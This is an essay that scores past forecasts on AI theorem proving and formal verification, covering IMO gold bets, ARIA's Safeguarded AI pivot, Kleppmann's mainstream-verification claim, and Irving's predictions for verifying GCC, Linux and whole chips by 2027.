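People disputed even what "gold by 2025" meant. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they were unsure whether an AI built after the contest but before the end of the year would count. Christiano explained there that the 8% estimate was for an AI built before the contest. Christiano had earlier estimated under 4% by the end of 2025, but raised it to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds.

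Christiano had used the definition of the IMO Grand Challenge, which asks for formal proofs that a computer can check. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that reached the gold-medal standard wrote in ordinary mathematical English, so on a strict reading their results would not have counted. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar, made on different terms after the release of GPT-4. The terms resembled those of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, except that the AI did not have to be open-source. OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems were closed, so their results could win this bet without settling the Metaculus question.

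Forecasters can argue even over a contest with six problems and a published medal threshold, so they will certainly argue over whether someone has "verified" an AI system. A usable forecasting question would have to specify the system, the property, the permitted assumptions and a judge.

### Superhuman and PhD-level provers

Christian Szegedy, who proposed translating the whole mathematical literature into formal language, originally had a target date of 2029 for a superhuman AI mathematician, and by 2024 had moved it to 2026. The revised date was right if "superhuman" means able to solve some problems that no person had solved, since AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI still fails on most of the open problems that researchers set it, so it would not yet meet a broader standard.

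Also in 2024, Steve Omohundro wrote in an online discussion that several experts expected language-model systems to prove theorems at human PhD level by 2026. This forecast has held up well. A good PhD student might hope to settle one open problem in several years, while DeepMind's agent settled nine statements from Erdős's collection in a single project.

Omohundro added that PhD-level proving would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. That has come true only for ordinary software, where security projects on compiled libraries and on Signal followed within months of the better provers. Proofs about large trained models have not followed. The experts correctly forecast the provers' ability, but using it to make AI safe also depends on specifications, world models and the structure of networks.

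### ARIA's change of plan

An institution makes a forecast when it decides what to fund, and it has money at stake. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. The plan made sense only if general models would not learn to use those tools soon enough without the team's work.

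In November 2025, ARIA dropped the selection of a team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, a trend over four or five models that matched measurements by the evaluation group METR. Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no team would be chosen, because many of the skills would soon "come online" by default. On hearing this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the selection immediately.

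ARIA's new forecast, that general models would suffice, has held up over its first year. Claude Fable 5 solved almost all of PutnamBench without extra training, and general models did most of the work in the big software projects of 2026. ARIA's earlier forecast was wrong in the same direction as Christiano's, by less time than a research programme lasts.

ARIA then put more effort into the tools themselves. They had been meant mainly for computer-controlled physical systems, and ARIA extended them to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of private wires. Part of the reasoning was that if AI will change society sooner, research has to be useful sooner, and computing research produces results faster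 than work on physical systems.

In 2026 ARIA invited proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects, Keystone, whose team includes researchers from Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland and is building verified software for serving language models. When many customers share one GPU, the software must keep each customer's queries separate and prevent any customer from bringing down the service for everyone. These are properties of the serving code and would hold whatever the model answered. ARIA's programme began with guarantees about how AI affects the world, and it now also funds proofs about the first two targets, where results are likely to come soonest.

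### Has verification gone mainstream?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that verification would go mainstream, which is too vague to check. Kleppmann also made the more easily judged claims that specialists still had to guide proof writing and that it might become fully automated "in the next few years". A year later, agents need much less guidance, but specialists still set up the large projects. The forecast of full automation is on track, but it is too early to say whether it will prove correct.

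Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Audits of machine-written proofs show that this has already happened. His forecast is the most useful one here because it identified what would still be hard.

Keles argues that verification has already become mainstream, citing a growing number of start-ups and the people now discussing it, including the creator of Claude Code, the chief executive of the web company Vercel and developers of the coding tools Codex and Cursor. Keles had written in December 2025 that AI was making verification mainstream, so he is judging his own forecast as well as Kleppmann's. His evidence also mostly shows interest in verification, not use of it. Kleppmann started from the claim that engineers in industry, even those who write software for aircraft and medical devices, rarely used formal methods. Showing that this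 has changed would require counting how many of them now do.

### The record so far

| Made | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem within ten years | Arguably 1996 | About 30 years too early |
| June 2020 | Survey: 16 of 130 expect a game changer within 5 years, 23 within 10 | Arguably 2025–26 | Most of those who answered too pessimistic |
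| November 2021 | Christiano: 8% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too low |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky: at least 16% for the same | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too low, by less |
| November 2021 | Christiano: 4% for the hardest problem by 2025 | Did not happen | None |
| Before 2024 | Szegedy: superhuman mathematician by 2029 | Arguably 2026 | 3 years too late |
| 2024 | Szegedy: the same by 2026 | Arguably 2026 | None |
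| 2024 | Experts cited by Omohundro: PhD-level proving by 2026 | Reached | None, or slightly late |
| Before November 2025 | ARIA: proving will need specialised systems | General models were enough | Too pessimistic about general models |
| December 2025 | Kleppmann: verification goes mainstream | Much more interest; use unmeasured | Cannot be scored |

Since 2020, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast machines would learn to prove theorems, but forecasts don't always err in this direction. Simon and Newell were too optimistic by decades.

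The recent errors are also less independent than they look. If four independent forecasts were each as likely to be too early as too late, all four would be too late only one time in 16. But the rapid improvement of large language models surprised Christiano, Szegedy, ARIA and most of the survey's respondents. That one surprise could have made all four forecasts too late, so the four errors are little more evidence of excessive caution than one would be. The forecasts made in 2024, after the improvement had become obvious, were about right. Anyone who now moves every date earlier because past forecasters were too cautious may be correcting an error that forecasters have already corrected.

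Nearly all the dated forecasts are also about finding proofs. The table contains no forecast of when ordinary engineers would use formal verification, or when a specification would win general agreement, that proved too pessimistic. In 2020, 82% of experts surveyed thought academics had definitely or probably missed opportunities to apply formal methods, which suggests that use had long lagged behind what was possible. There is good reason to expect rapid progress in proof search, but much less reason to expect rapid adoption.

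### Irving's predictions for the end of 2027

Irving, who co-wrote the RAND report, has made three predictions that are specific enough to check. He expects that by the end of 2027, the compilers clang and GCC will have been proved correct, Linux will have been proved free of memory errors, and at least one major company will have verified a whole chip. All three predictions concern conventional engineering and are still open.

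CompCert showed that people can verify a C compiler, but its developers wrote it for that purpose, and it has about 100,000 lines including the proofs, while GCC has over ten million. Dodds considers verifying GCC expensive rather than difficult, and AI reduces that expense. But GCC contains bugs, which its developers would have to find and fix before a proof could succeed. It also compiles C++, whose official definition is thousands of pages of English prose.

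The specification is the weak point in a proof that GCC is correct. If an AI turned the prose of the standard into a formal specification, the proof would show that GCC agrees with the AI's reading of the standard. Many AI-written specifications still fail audits, and models that see the code tend to copy its mistakes, so an AI that consulted GCC's source might well define a bug as correct behaviour. Someone could announce a proof by the deadline, and compiler experts could spend years arguing about whether its specification matches the standard.

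Demand for a verified compiler may also be weaker than it appears. One reason to want one is to ensure that a property proved about source code still holds after compilation. The crash proofs from Anthropic and Theorem don't depend on the compiler being correct, because they are about compiled code. If that approach spreads, fewer people will pay to verify GCC, and the prediction could fail even though verifying it was technically possible.

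**Linux.** Here the specification is the easy part, since memory safety has a standard meaning. Size is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The crash proofs for the 123 libraries cost very roughly between $1.70 and $9.40 per line. Linux has about 40 million lines, so at the same rates it would cost

40 million × $1.70 = $68 million to 40 million × $9.40 = $376 million.

If prices fell 13-fold in the year before the deadline, the proof would cost about $5 million to $29 million, which a few large companies could easily share. Much of Linux consists of drivers for particular devices, so a proof for one common configuration would cost even less.

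But the rates come from single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory. The Linux kernel runs on many processors at once, and its memory errors often depend on the order in which two processors access the same data. It also lets devices write directly to memory, so the proof would need a model of each device. Developers change the code every day. A proof for one configuration seems possible by the end of 2027, but one that covers all of Linux and stays up to date seems unlikely.

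Hardware companies start from a stronger position. Several respondents to the 2020 survey said chip designers had used formal methods for years, for example to check that two versions of a circuit do the same thing, and three saw virtually no gap between research and practice in hardware. However, they were talking mostly about parts of a design, while Irving's prediction is about a whole chip.

The most relevant progress comes from outside the industry. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directed a group of AI agents for five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions, and verified a complete system from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The paper describes the different grades of assurance for the layers. Its author is a specialist who built a proof system and once taught at Caltech, and he does not claim that other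 researchers could do the same. A commercial processor is far more complicated than anything one person designs in five weeks, but a large company has many such specialists and would have a year to do the work.

This prediction might be the most likely to come true but also the hardest to confirm, because chip makers keep their designs secret. Garavel and colleagues quote a respondent who complained that some firms never publish their successes with formal methods.

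### No dates for trained models

None of these forecasts covers the third target, trained networks, or the fourth, the behaviour of large models. The 2020 survey came close to the third when one participant listed verifying a system with a neural network controller among the field's challenging research problems, but the participant didn't say when it might be solved. The nearest thing to a date for the fourth is Hatfield-Dodds's remark about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, which was meant to call the idea hopeless, not as an estimate.

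A dated question about the third target would be easy to write. One example is whether, by the end of 2029, a verifier at VNN-COMP will settle 90% of the robustness problems for a transformer with at least 100 million parameters, with no wrong answers. Such a transformer would be over a thousand times the size of the competition's current ones. Forecasters could put odds on this today, and the organisers' results would resolve the question.

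The fourth target has no agreed formal statement, so nobody can yet write such a question for it. Forecasters could start by asking whether several AI companies and their critics will accept the same formal definition of one harmful behaviour by a given date, though better provers would hardly affect the answer.
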